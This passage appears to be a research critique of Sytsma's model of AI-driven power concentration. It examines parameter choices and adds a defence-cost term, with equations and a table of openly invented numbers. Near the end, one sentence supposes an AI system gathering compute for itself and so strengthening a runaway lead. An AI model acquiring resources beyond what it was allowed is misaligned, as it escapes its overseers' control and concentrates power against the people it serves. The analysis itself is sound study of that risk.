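Acting earlier helped. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower began early. But the policy is weak against this feedback by design. Even the strong version lowers λ_x by only 0.06, for example from 0.25 to 0.19, at which point the gap keeps widening. The result shows that a modest restriction can't stop a powerful feedback, but it doesn't rule out that a stronger, feasible restriction could.

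The overall results depend even more on how Sytsma chose λ_x. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of runs, and all of those runs had to diverge. More than half of the rest converged. Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive λ_x reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of those with a negative one. If the range had stopped at 0.10, about 42% of all runs would have converged, roughly double the published 20%. The published figure therefore can't be used to estimate how likely convergence is.

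The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a series of guesses. Sytsma starts with software progress of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale and assumes automated research makes it four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 a year. He also assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite imitation. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or 0.53. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the limit would be 0.21.

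The work of Cunningham and colleagues is also relevant to λ_x. If AI research is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, better technology doesn't make a leader's technology grow faster in percentage terms, and λ_x is probably negative for now. Sytsma's model would then usually predict convergence, though about one run in 20 would produce a hundredfold gap. But if AI research crosses the threshold and imitation doesn't keep up, the model predicts divergence in every run. Measuring this feedback would therefore help predict future concentration more than running thousands more simulations would.

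### Adding a defence cost to the model

Sytsma's model has no term for the cost of guarding a lead, and he acknowledges that it leaves out alliances. One simple way to add a defence cost is to assume it uses some of the income the leader would otherwise spend on hardware, which lowers μ.

Suppose hardware is scarce, λ_x and λ_h are both −0.2, β is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. The gap widens because βμ, at 0.05, is greater than λ_x (λ_h + μ), at 0.02. It stops widening if μ falls below about 0.057, which would require defence to use up 43% of the extra income that the leader puts into hardware. That is far more than the average company spends on security, but a state at war might spend it. If λ_x is positive, however, the technology gap would keep growing even if defence used up all of this income.

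For a defence cost to limit a lead that feeds itself, it has to grow faster than the feedback does. Sytsma mentions a similar possibility in a footnote. If the follower catches up faster when it is further behind, unlimited divergence can turn into a very large but finite gap. A defence cost could work in the same way if a bigger lead provoked more attacks and more opposition. As an illustration, let x now stand for the leader's overall advantage, again as a logarithm, and let it change by

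dx/dt = 0.1x − cx²

a year. The first term is the feedback that widens the gap, and the second is what defence and resistance take away. The gap stops growing when the two are equal, at x = 0.1/c. The table starts with a leader twice as large as its rival. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured c.

| Strength of the defence term (c) | Lead after 20 years | Eventual lead | Leader's eventual share |
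|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 to 1 | no limit | nears 100% |
| 0.02 | 15 to 1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 4.9 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

In every row except the first, the lead limits itself. But at c = 0.02 the limit is 148 to 1, which hardly differs from total dominance. The defence cost still slows the lead's growth, so that after 20 years it is 15 to 1 instead of 168 to 1, and rivals have more time to respond. At c = 0.1, the leader never reaches three times its rival's size.

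The form of the cost matters as well as its size. If defence took away cx instead of cx², the lead would never settle at a limit, but would shrink to nothing if c were above 0.1 and grow without end if c were below 0.1. The cost in this model depends on the leader's advantage over its rival, whereas the defence exponent relates cost to absolute size.

The eventual lead is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback. Doubling the feedback from 0.1 to 0.2 squares the lead, raising it from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1 when c = 0.1, and from 148:1 to about 22,000:1 when c = 0.02. To keep the lead below 9:1, c must be above 0.046 when the feedback is 0.1, but above 0.23 when it is 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range for λ_x. Limits that held a leader back while people did the research might therefore be far too weak once AI did it. An AI system that gathered compute for itself could have unusually strong feedback,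 but it would probably also provoke more resistance than a firm or a state.

The formula also ignores the fact that rivals have less to resist with as they fall behind. The rival's size relative to the leader's is e^(−x), so a simple correction is to multiply the defence term by that amount:

dx/dt = 0.1x − cx² × e^(−x)

If c is below about 0.27, resistance is never strong enough to stop the lead from growing. At c = 0.3, a lead that starts below 4.5 to 1 settles at about 1.9 to 1, while one that starts above 4.5 to 1 grows without limit. A leader could therefore stay near 1.9 to 1 for years, then pass 4.5 to 1 and keep growing after one lucky breakthrough or a short period in which its rivals failed to respond. In Sytsma's simulations, the longest and strongest head starts give the leader a sevenfold advantage in technology within two years, before any feedback has added to it.
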